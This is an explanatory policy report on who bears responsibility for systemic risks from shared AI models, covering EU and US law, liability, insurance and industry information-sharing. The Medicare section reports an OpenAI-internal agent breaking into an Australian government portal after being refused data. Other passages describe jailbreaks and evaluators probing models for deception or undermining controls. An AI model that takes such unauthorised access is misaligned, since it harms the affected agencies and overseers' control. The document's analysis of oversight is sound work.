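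Gardhouse and colleagues describe a fairly harmless example in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. Months later, with better models and a second agent in charge, the business did much better. But when the same system moved to *The Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Its success in Anthropic's office poorly predicted how it would do at the newspaper. A spending limit there would have capped the losses, whatever the staff persuaded the agent to do.

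Reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards is often too late because the agent has already acted. Reed and colleagues conclude that organisations need technical limits on what an agent can do. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds that whoever has to defend a result should keep control of the evidence, the review and the final approval, even if outside systems do the work. In the hospital, an agent could propose moving a patient down the queue, but a clinician would have to approve the move and the hospital would keep the log.

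Agents also make the roles less distinct. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that the distinctions between actors are often unclear for general-purpose AI, which makes it slower and more expensive to establish who is responsible. A hospital that connects its triage agent to the bed-booking system has done part of a vendor's job. A workable rule is that whoever adds a tool to an agent has to test the agent and tool together.

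Some of the organisations that an agent affects are outside the value chain. *Deviant Machines* gives developers the primary duty of prevention in most cases, but finds that in three incidents other organisations controlled the easiest safeguards: a blocklist at PyPI (a public software library), identity checks at the code-hosting site GitHub, and a test server at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. None of these organisations had agreed to supervise anyone's agent. They have good reason to secure their own systems, but they cannot prepare for a specific agent they have never heard of. The developer or deployer that discovers an intrusion should therefore have to tell the affected organisations immediately.

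## What law, liability and insurance require of each actor

In December 2026, the developer of the model behind the triage assistant already has duties under the EU's AI Act. Most of the Act's duties for the vendor and the 40 hospitals won't apply for at least another year. Until then, those organisations mainly have to follow their contracts and older rules, such as those on medical devices. Courts usually get involved only after a patient is harmed.

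### The AI Act's chain of duties

Article 53 of the Act requires developers to give vendors that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' abilities and limits and meet their own legal duties. Developers must also keep more detailed documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to write either set of documentation, unless the model poses a systemic risk as the Act defines it. A hospital that installs an exempt model may therefore have to find the model's weaknesses itself.

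Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. Their developers must test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the models from theft. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

The 2025 code of practice turns both articles into more specific steps. Developers that sign it agree to answer a vendor's request for more information within 14 days, unless the circumstances are exceptional. When they learn that their model was involved in a serious incident, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major security breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health. These deadlines help patients only if the hospital and the vendor tell the developer about incidents such as a missed heart attack.

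OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that sign can use the code to show how they comply with the Act. But according to the amendments that the European Union published in July 2026, the code gives no presumption of conformity, so the authorities don't have to assume that a developer that follows it has obeyed the law.

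The Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses, which makes the triage vendor the "provider" of a high-risk system. It will have to manage risks, test the product, write instructions, make human oversight possible and monitor how the product performs in hospitals. Under Article 25, as adopted in 2024, a hospital takes over these duties if it puts its own name on the assistant, modifies it substantially, or adapts some other system to a high-risk use. For example, a hospital that set up an ordinary office chatbot to rank emergency patients would become a provider. The chatbot's supplier would then have to give the hospital information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses beforehand, which suppliers have an obvious reason to do.

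Article 25 also requires the vendor of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts to agree in writing on the information and technical help the vendor will get. The 2026 amendments introduced fines for breaching these cooperation duties. For large companies, the fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer that gives a medical vendor too little information about an update could therefore eventually face action from a regulator.

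A company that retrains a general-purpose model can become responsible for the altered model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that it does when the retraining uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model at the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that computing, so the test misses some of the modifications that matter most for safety.

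Article 26 of the EU AI Act covers deployers of high-risk systems. A hospital must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to staff with the training and authority for it, monitor the system's performance, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital finds a risk, it must stop using the system and tell the vendor and the authorities. The article does not require the hospital to have a fallback or compare its results with those of other hospitals. The vendor's monitoring duty comes closer to providing the pooled miss rate that 40 hospitals would need, though the Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on how vendors should do this monitoring.

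### What applies in December 2026

The July amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) points out. The original timetable, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, started those duties in August 2025 but delayed fines against developers by a year.

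| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI | Vendors and deployers | February 2025, in softer form since July 2026 |
| Documentation and systemic risk (Articles 53 and 55) | Developers | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Fines for breaching those articles | Developers | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on public matters | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
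| Mark generated content so that software can detect it | Companies that supply generators | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, including Articles 25 and 26 | Vendors and deployers | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Vendors and deployers | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

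The triage assistant is on the list of high-risk uses and is probably also a medical device, so a cautious vendor will prepare for the earlier of the two dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by the deadline will have to comply only if their vendors substantially modify them. A vendor that sells the assistant to one private hospital before the deadline can therefore keep selling the same design to others afterwards. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then leave the product unchanged. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a substantial modification. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, whether or not they are modified.

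Supervision is also split between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office oversees general-purpose models and most systems that a developer or its corporate group builds on its own model. National authorities oversee independent vendors and the hospitals that buy from them. If one model misjudged chest pain in products sold in ten countries, each national authority might receive a few reports, and the AI Office would need to hear from several of them to see the pattern.

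Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents make this division even harder to apply, because the Act assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable and that each company has a clear role. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk class, since nobody sells them for a listed purpose. The Act would impose few duties on a hospital that uses an agent for office work, even if the agent could access the booking system.

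### American rules for the largest developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state revised to resemble California's law, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on new models before release.

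California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York gives them 72 hours. Neither law places duties on a hospital or bank that only uses a model. California defines a catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage through means such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A flaw that delayed treatment for one patient a week across 40 hospitals would not qualify, however long it lasted.

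The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. That is a month before minimum standards for their internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027. The accord puts no obligations on deployers. Companies that break a voluntary promise risk mainly embarrassment, unless they have repeated it in a contract or misled investors.

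Of the AI-specific rules described so far, only the EU's give deployers duties of their own.

### Rules for suppliers that many firms share

A model can meet every requirement for accuracy and documentation and still be unavailable when it is needed. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) distinguishes laws about whether an AI system deserves trust from laws about whether a service can continue without it. Financial regulators have gone furthest with laws on continuity.

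The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of its technology contracts, consider whether it depends too heavily on one supplier, and plan how it would leave suppliers that support critical functions. Supervisors combine the registers to find suppliers that many firms share. They can then designate a supplier as critical, based partly on how much damage its failure would do and how easily firms could switch. EU supervisors can inspect a critical supplier, make recommendations and fine it for refusing to cooperate. If the supplier ignores a recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using it.

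The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, had 19 names. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google (which also develops models), but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A developer can also be missing from a register if a bank uses its model through a software vendor that doesn't disclose whose model it runs.

The UK has a similar regime for critical third parties, under which the Treasury designates suppliers and financial regulators set rules for them. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for not designating any suppliers and urged it to designate major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year. In July, Shelby wrote that commentators were still expecting AI suppliers to be designated.

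Even a designated developer would be accountable under these regimes only for its services to the financial sector. The 40 hospitals would benefit if their supplier became more reliable for all its customers, but nobody would have to count how many emergency departments relied on that supplier.

Resilience rules also work better for outages than for wrong answers. UK banks set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, often a maximum number of hours of disruption. Shelby describes a credit-scoring model that keeps answering on time while its scores get worse for a new group of customers. Because the service never stops, the bank never exceeds its limit. Shelby proposes that firms define in advance how inaccurate a model can become before it counts as having failed. For the triage assistant, that could mean a maximum miss rate as well as a maximum outage.

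### Who pays after harm

Lawyers call the cost test from the previous section the "least-cost avoider" principle, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed. American courts use a related test for negligence, named after the judge Learned Hand. Under this test, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm the precaution could be expected to prevent.

Suppose a faulty update has a 2% chance each year of causing €10 million of harm across the 40 hospitals, and a €50,000 test by the vendor would cut the chance to 0.5%. The test prevents an expected €150,000 of harm, so the vendor should run it. If each hospital could instead protect its own patients with a €5,000 test, each test would prevent only €3,750 of expected harm. A court would have little reason to call a hospital negligent for skipping it, and 40 separate tests would cost four times as much as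 the vendor's.

Negligence also depends on whether a company could have foreseen the harm. Reed and colleagues cite Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors may be unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system works. An injured patient could then lose a negligence claim even though the AI assistant was plainly wrong.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive avoids much of this problem. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product, and a person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The patient can claim against the vendor, and also against the developer if the defect was in the model that the vendor built into the product.

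A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Older software stays under the previous directive, although a substantial update can count as a new product. Lawyers have long disputed whether the previous directive applies to software. A separate proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

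The directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't compensate a hospital for overtime during an outage or an applicant for a job they didn't get. A hospital that carelessly used a product that had no defect would instead be liable under national medical negligence law. Deployers can also be liable for what an AI system tells the public. Trout and colleagues cite Air Canada, which had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented.

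Under the directive, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, meaning the patient can collect the whole sum from any of them. Suppose a patient is owed €1 million, the vendor was 80% responsible and the developer 20%, and the vendor is bankrupt. If each company owed only its own share, the patient would get €200,000. With joint and several liability, the developer pays the full €1 million and has little hope of recovering the vendor's €800,000.

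This protects patients and gives developers a reason to find out which vendors use their models in medicine. It could also lead developers to refuse small vendors, which might leave hospitals with fewer suppliers.

Contracts can't take away the patient's rights under the directive, but they influence who finally bears the loss. A common term caps a supplier's liability at one year's fees. If the triage vendor pays its developer €400,000 a year and a flaw in the model costs the vendor €10 million, such a cap lets it recover at most 4% of that loss. Developers promise to cover some of their customers' losses, especially from copyright claims over a model's output. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes these promises as narrow, because no developer will accept unlimited liability for everything its customers build.

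### Harms without a claimant

A lawsuit requires an injured person who can show who caused the injury. In the example where an update raises the share of missed emergencies from 5% to 7%, the 40 hospitals miss 140 patients in a month instead of 100. Each of the 140 patients has about a 29% chance of being one of the extra 40. Courts commonly require a claimant to show that the alleged cause more likely than not led to the injury, so on these figures alone all 140 claims could fail, even though the update harmed 40 people.

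Better records could solve this. If the vendor had kept the old version and the hospitals had kept each patient's data, an expert could rerun the 140 cases and see which ones the old version would have caught. But the AI Act requires a hospital to keep its logs for only six months, while the Product Liability Directive normally gives a patient three years to claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Hospitals may keep other medical records much longer, but those may not show which version of the model the nurse was using.

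For other systemic harms, the people affected have no legal right on which to base a claim. No employer owed the 10,000 young people a traineeship, and readers have no claim against a search engine when the gardening website that used to answer their questions closes. The website's owner might have a copyright or competition case, but pursuing it could cost far more than the site earns.

Collective lawsuits help when many people have small but valid claims. Since July 2026, approved consumer organisations in the EU have been able to bring them over breaches of the AI Act. These organisations could sue a company that unlawfully misled a million users, but not over harm that built up from a million lawful decisions.

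### Why insurers struggle to spread an upstream fault

Trout and colleagues note that some harms never become insurance claims because nobody can sue over them. Insurers face another problem, which they call accumulation risk, if the claims that do arise all arrive together.

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a €1 million loss. If the losses are independent, an insurer covering all the firms can expect ten claims a year on average, and more than 20 in a year less than once every 500 years. With €10 million in premiums and another €10 million in reserve, it can cover the claims in almost every year. If the firms instead all share one model and have losses only when it fails, the insurer needs €1 billion in the year of the failure.

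If investors want an 8% annual return for putting their money at risk, the reserve adds about €800 to each firm's premium when losses are independent and about €79,000 when they are shared. The total premium rises from about €10,800 to €89,000 for the same average loss. The calculation exaggerates the difference for a very large insurer, which can hold one reserve against storms, earthquakes and model failures because these rarely happen in the same year. But the insurer would have to estimate how much a model failure could cost with almost no past failures to base the estimate on.

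Leung and colleagues tested the concentration of AI suppliers against six conditions for insurability. Two conditions hold, because failures occur at random times and customers don't cause them on purpose. The probability of a failure is only partly measurable. The losses aren't independent, the largest possible loss has no clear limit, and the premium would probably exceed what customers would pay.

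Accumulation can occur without a technical fault. Trout and colleagues point out that a single court ruling could increase the liability of thousands of policyholders overnight. They see some reason for optimism because developers run several model families and, they believe, most application vendors keep a backup with another developer. But they acknowledge that nobody systematically tracks how many AI agents depend on the same few suppliers.

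### Exclusions and new cover in 2026

Many existing insurance policies may cover AI losses because insurers didn't consider AI when writing them. Trout and colleagues report that this "silent" cover accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. Leung and colleagues document that insurers are now adding exclusions to old policies and selling separate AI cover.

| Company | Change | Date |
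|---|---|---|
| Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording | Forms that let US insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies | January 2026 |
| W. R. Berkley | Broad AI exclusion for directors', professional and fiduciary liability | Filed late 2025 |
| Armilla | Limit for AI liability cover raised to $25 million | January 2026 |
| Testudo | New AI liability cover for mid-sized companies | January 2026 |
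| Munich Re's HSB | New AI liability cover for small businesses | March 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Cover of up to $50 million, tied to an audit | Launched July 2025 |

Leung and colleagues compared 26 products and exclusions with 55 kinds of AI threat. Where public material addressed a threat, the stated position was cover in 53% of cases, exclusion in 20% and unclear in the rest. They relied largely on marketing material, so 53% is an upper limit, and actual policies may cover less. They found no public product that covers losses accumulating across many policyholders at once.

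Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of an upstream model for now, because no single policyholder can control them. The triage vendor's policy would then pay if the vendor's instructions caused a missed heart attack, but not if the model did. The vendor would be uninsured for a fault that could hit all its competitors on the same day. To apply the exclusion, the insurer would also need logs that separate the two causes, and many companies don't keep them. The lead author works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and so has a commercial interest in the paper's view that the market can grow quickly.

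Insurers can impose duties before any law does. An underwriter may ask a hospital whether its AI system acts or only advises, how often staff override it, who can reverse an update, and when someone last tested it. A hospital with good answers might pay a lower premium. An insurer that covers 300 hospitals also has a reason to count how many use the same model, which no company in the value chain is responsible for doing. But it can count them only if it asks, and it would have no reason to ask if its policies excluded AI risk entirely.

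Leung and colleagues compare several ways to fill the insurance gap. Hospitals could form a mutual insurer, although members that all used one model would be pooling the same loss. Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which pay out after a defined event, such as an outage lasting a set number of hours, but the same outage may cost one firm nothing and ruin another. A government could cover losses above some limit, as the United States did for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This guarantee could make companies less careful, and no AI failure has yet been bad enough to create much political demand for one.

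### Which systemic risks the rules reach

The strictest duties on developers concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which are risks that a single model can create. Rules for risks that arise from shared dependence are less complete. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to covering risks to public knowledge. It requires very large platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks, including effects on elections and public debate. The 2026 amendments make those assessments the starting point for supervising AI built into such services, which could include Google's AI summaries.

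| Systemic risk | What the rules reach | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A shared supplier goes down | Financial firms' exit plans, and suppliers designated as critical | A similar regime for AI suppliers to hospitals |
| A shared model quietly gets worse | Developers' documentation; vendors' monitoring from December 2027; injuries to patients | Combining results from rival vendors; a firm deadline for warning every vendor |
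| A few developers dominate | Mergers and abuse of market power | Dependence that involves no abuse |
| Fakes mislead the public | Marking and disclosure | Generators that people run privately without marking |
| Fewer people pay for new reporting | Some risk assessment by very large search engines | Replacing the lost income |
| Employers stop hiring trainees | Almost nothing in AI law | The combined effect of lawful decisions |

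A health ministry could start to address the first two gaps without a new theory of liability. It could require hospitals to list the models behind their critical systems, as banks list their technology suppliers under DORA. If 40 entries were for the same model, the ministry would at least know which departments to contact when that model failed.

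## Joint initiatives and when they work

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a ridge in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots. Similarly, if a triage vendor finds a fault in a shared model and warns only its own customers, the fault could still harm patients triaged with its competitors' products.

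### What organisations pool

Aviation responded by pooling incident reports. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The aviation regulator pays for it, but NASA, which cannot fine anyone, collects the reports and removes the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though accidents and crimes don't qualify. NASA has received over two million reports and sends out alerts based on them. Nobody can count the crashes this has prevented. AI has no equivalent system on that scale, and public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news stories.

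AI developers do pool information about threats and vulnerabilities. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement covering three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes:

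- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards)
- attempts to break into models or manipulate them
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Under the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, a company that receives a jailbreak may try it on its own model and train the model to resist it, but may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. According to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures, and have used them to develop tests for risky requests about biology and hacking. The Forum credits the first year of sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements". It doesn't publish how many reports were shared, any example of a corrected flaw or how long corrections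 took, so outsiders can't tell how well the agreement works.

Competitors can also undergo the same outside assessment. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR published its findings on all four in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, noting where companies withheld information that mattered to its conclusions.

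Companies that share a standard need to tell one another much less. For example, companies that adopt the C2PA standard for content provenance only have to agree on a format. However, few viewers see C2PA labels because most platforms don't display them.

Some threats call for shared funding. In 2014 researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypted traffic for much of the web. The project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. After the discovery, about a dozen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years to a fund for essential open-source software, which paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. Thousands of other companies used OpenSSL and paid nothing, but the donors still contributed because they had enough to lose from another Heartbleed, like the large firm that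 buys a fallback for its own protection.

### Shared databases of abuse images

The most developed precedent is the system for finding known images of child sexual abuse. When specialists at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) confirm that an image shows abuse, they add its digital fingerprint to a list that platforms can share without sharing the images. The fingerprint is a number computed from the picture's visual pattern, so it changes little when someone resizes or compresses the file, unlike the hashes in provenance records, which change with any edit. A platform computes the fingerprint of each upload, compares it with the list, and blocks and reports any match.

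Sharing one review among platforms saves a lot of work. If 20 platforms each reviewed the same 10,000 images at a minute per image, their staff would spend about 3,300 hours looking at child abuse. A single shared review would take about 167 hours.

US law requires platforms to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, but not to search for it. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 20.5 million reports in 2024, down from 36.2 million in 2023. Part of the fall came from a change that let platforms combine related reports, so the totals are a poor measure of how many children the system protects.

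Adults can use a similar service, StopNCII.org, for intimate images that someone has shared or threatens to share without their consent. The person in the picture creates the fingerprint on their own device, and only the fingerprint leaves it. Microsoft reported that by the end of August 2024 it had used the service's list to act on 268,899 images in Bing search. NCMEC's Take It Down offers the same help for pictures taken before the person turned 18. Both services let an affected person start the process without first persuading a company that the harm is real.

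Fingerprints work for prohibited images because such an image is prohibited wherever it appears, though they miss images that nobody has reported, including new ones made with AI. Bad triage advice cannot be fingerprinted in this way, since "this patient can wait" may be right for one person and fatal for another. A fingerprint can catch a known jailbreak, but an attacker can reword the jailbreak to avoid detection. For faults in AI models, it is therefore more useful to share test cases, which each company can run on its own system.

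### Four qualities that no single body has

The system works because several bodies divide the labour. Abbott and Snidal argued in 2009 that no single kind of non-state body has all four of the qualities by which they assign regulatory tasks. Applied to some of the organisations that could oversee AI, their test gives roughly these results:

| Body | Independence | Representativeness | Expertise | Operational capacity |
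|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Low, since developers run it | Six large companies | Strong on models | Members can correct their own models |
| METR | Partial, since it relies on companies for access | Low | Strong on testing | Can investigate and publish, but not order changes |
| NCMEC | Separate from the platforms | Works with victims and families | Strong on abuse images | Keeps the list, but platforms remove the images |
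| Association of hospitals | Separate from vendors, but not from hospitals | Good for hospitals, and for patients if they have seats | Strong on emergency care | Can collect outcomes, but not correct a model |
| Medical device regulator | High | Indirect, through elected government | Strong on medical safety, often weaker on AI | Can order a product off the market |

These bodies have different weaknesses, so they can compensate for one another. Adding a seventh large developer to the Forum would improve its knowledge of models but do little to make it more independent.

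### What experts favoured in 2024, and what followed

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked specialists which measures by developers would reduce systemic risks. Of the 303 people invited, 76 gave complete responses. They rated 27 measures against four dangers named in the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons and other serious threats to public safety, and harmful bias. Participants also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

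Reporting incidents and sharing security information ranked highest overall, but nearly two-thirds of participants included outside audits before release in their lists of ten, more than any other measure. The percentages below show the range of agreement across the four dangers.

| Measure | Agreed it would be effective | Adoption by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% | Legal duties in the EU and California; voluntary sharing through the Forum |
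| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Required of the largest developers in the EU and California |
| Outside audit before release | 62–87% | Partial, mostly through voluntary agreements |
| Outside review of a company's own tests | 63–83% | Pilots |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | California law protects some employees of large developers |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger a halt | 51–78% | Little; companies mostly set their own |

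The survey doesn't show that adopting these measures has made anyone safer. Uuk and colleagues asked participants to assume that the law required every measure, companies carried it out properly and a capable regulator supervised them. Few of the arrangements in the last column meet those conditions. Only about 8% of participants worked in industry. Three of the six authors worked for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation. Some participants said that audits alone might miss complex, long-term risks, and one warned that too many incident reports could overwhelm the people reading them.

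### The Medicare breach

Incident reporting, the measure experts rated highest, failed in an important case in 2026. On 19 June, an AI agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into another agency's statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

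Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released.

| Period | Delay |
|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June until OpenAI's security team had documented it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September | At least 29 days |
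| From the email until the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials knew | 9 days |

OpenAI discovered the intrusion while reviewing billions of past agent runs, which makes its delay in finding the intrusion easier to excuse than its delay in telling Services Australia. If OpenAI had followed a five-day limit, like the one for reporting major security breaches in the EU's code of practice, Services Australia would have heard about the intrusion by 17 August. But the EU's limit covers reports to the AI Office, which would still have to tell the victim.

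The Australian side was slow too. OpenAI emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff found the message in a daily check almost 36 hours later. They did not confirm the vulnerability until 15 September. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure, and that the breach may have involved three other government systems.

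The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between sharing information, reporting an incident to an authority and responding to it. The distinction is useful here because a faster email would have achieved little if nobody had opened it. The Forum also warns that tight deadlines can produce unreliable reports if they assume that a company has already found the cause. A first warning only needs to identify the server, say what the agent did and give a phone number for someone who can answer questions. The full analysis, including the cause, can follow weeks later.

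The Forum's agreement could have helped OpenAI warn Google or Meta about such behaviour, but Services Australia isn't a member. Even if developers in a closed group share everything they know with each other, the victim can remain uninformed.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside tests of finished products would not have caught the Medicare agent, because it was running inside OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more generally that testing a model just before release comes too late for dangers that arise during its development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive or undermine their developers, does such work itself and so has an interest in this conclusion, but its argument fits the Medicare case.

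Anthropic announced in October that it was giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that outsiders can examine material the company can't publish, such as commercially sensitive details of training. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's publications, but the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

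That power proved important within weeks. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR disclosed that it could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it cut information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, since publishing that information could intensify the race that safety researchers worry about. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement. A second assessor with the same access could check that judgement without publishing the removed evidence.

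METR was at least able to disagree publicly with its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with narrower pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions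 and limits of its work, so readers can at least learn what it could not examine.

Altman had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilots appear much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the access falls short of the promise.

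SE Gyges (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges is right about authority, but METR's published disagreement shows that an assessor without formal power can still tell the public something a company might prefer not to hear.

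These assessors mainly look for models that deceive people, escape control or speed up AI research. Nobody has asked them to check whether an update has made 40 emergency departments slightly worse.

### A joint warning about cryptography

In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026, the two competitors announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

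Outsiders had some grounds for believing the companies. *The Record* reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use. The companies also said that the weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, and brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027. That was enough for banks and hospitals to plan the same move without knowing how the attack works.

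This sequence was better than the one in the Medicare case, because governments heard before the public did and the public received usable advice. But the two companies decided what to withhold, and a hospital still can't tell which of its systems needs attention most urgently. Whether the warning reduces harm will depend on how quickly thousands of organisations replace old software.

### Antitrust law

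Competitors that discuss safety also take a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in the United States. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

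American law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement to fix prices or limit output as illegal in itself, and judge most other agreements by their effects. Developers that jointly delayed better models could look like manufacturers that agree to produce less, since customers would get a worse product for their money. But customers who sue have to show that the developers agreed to the delay. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough, because each may have made the same decision independently.

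Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published experts' views on the question in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

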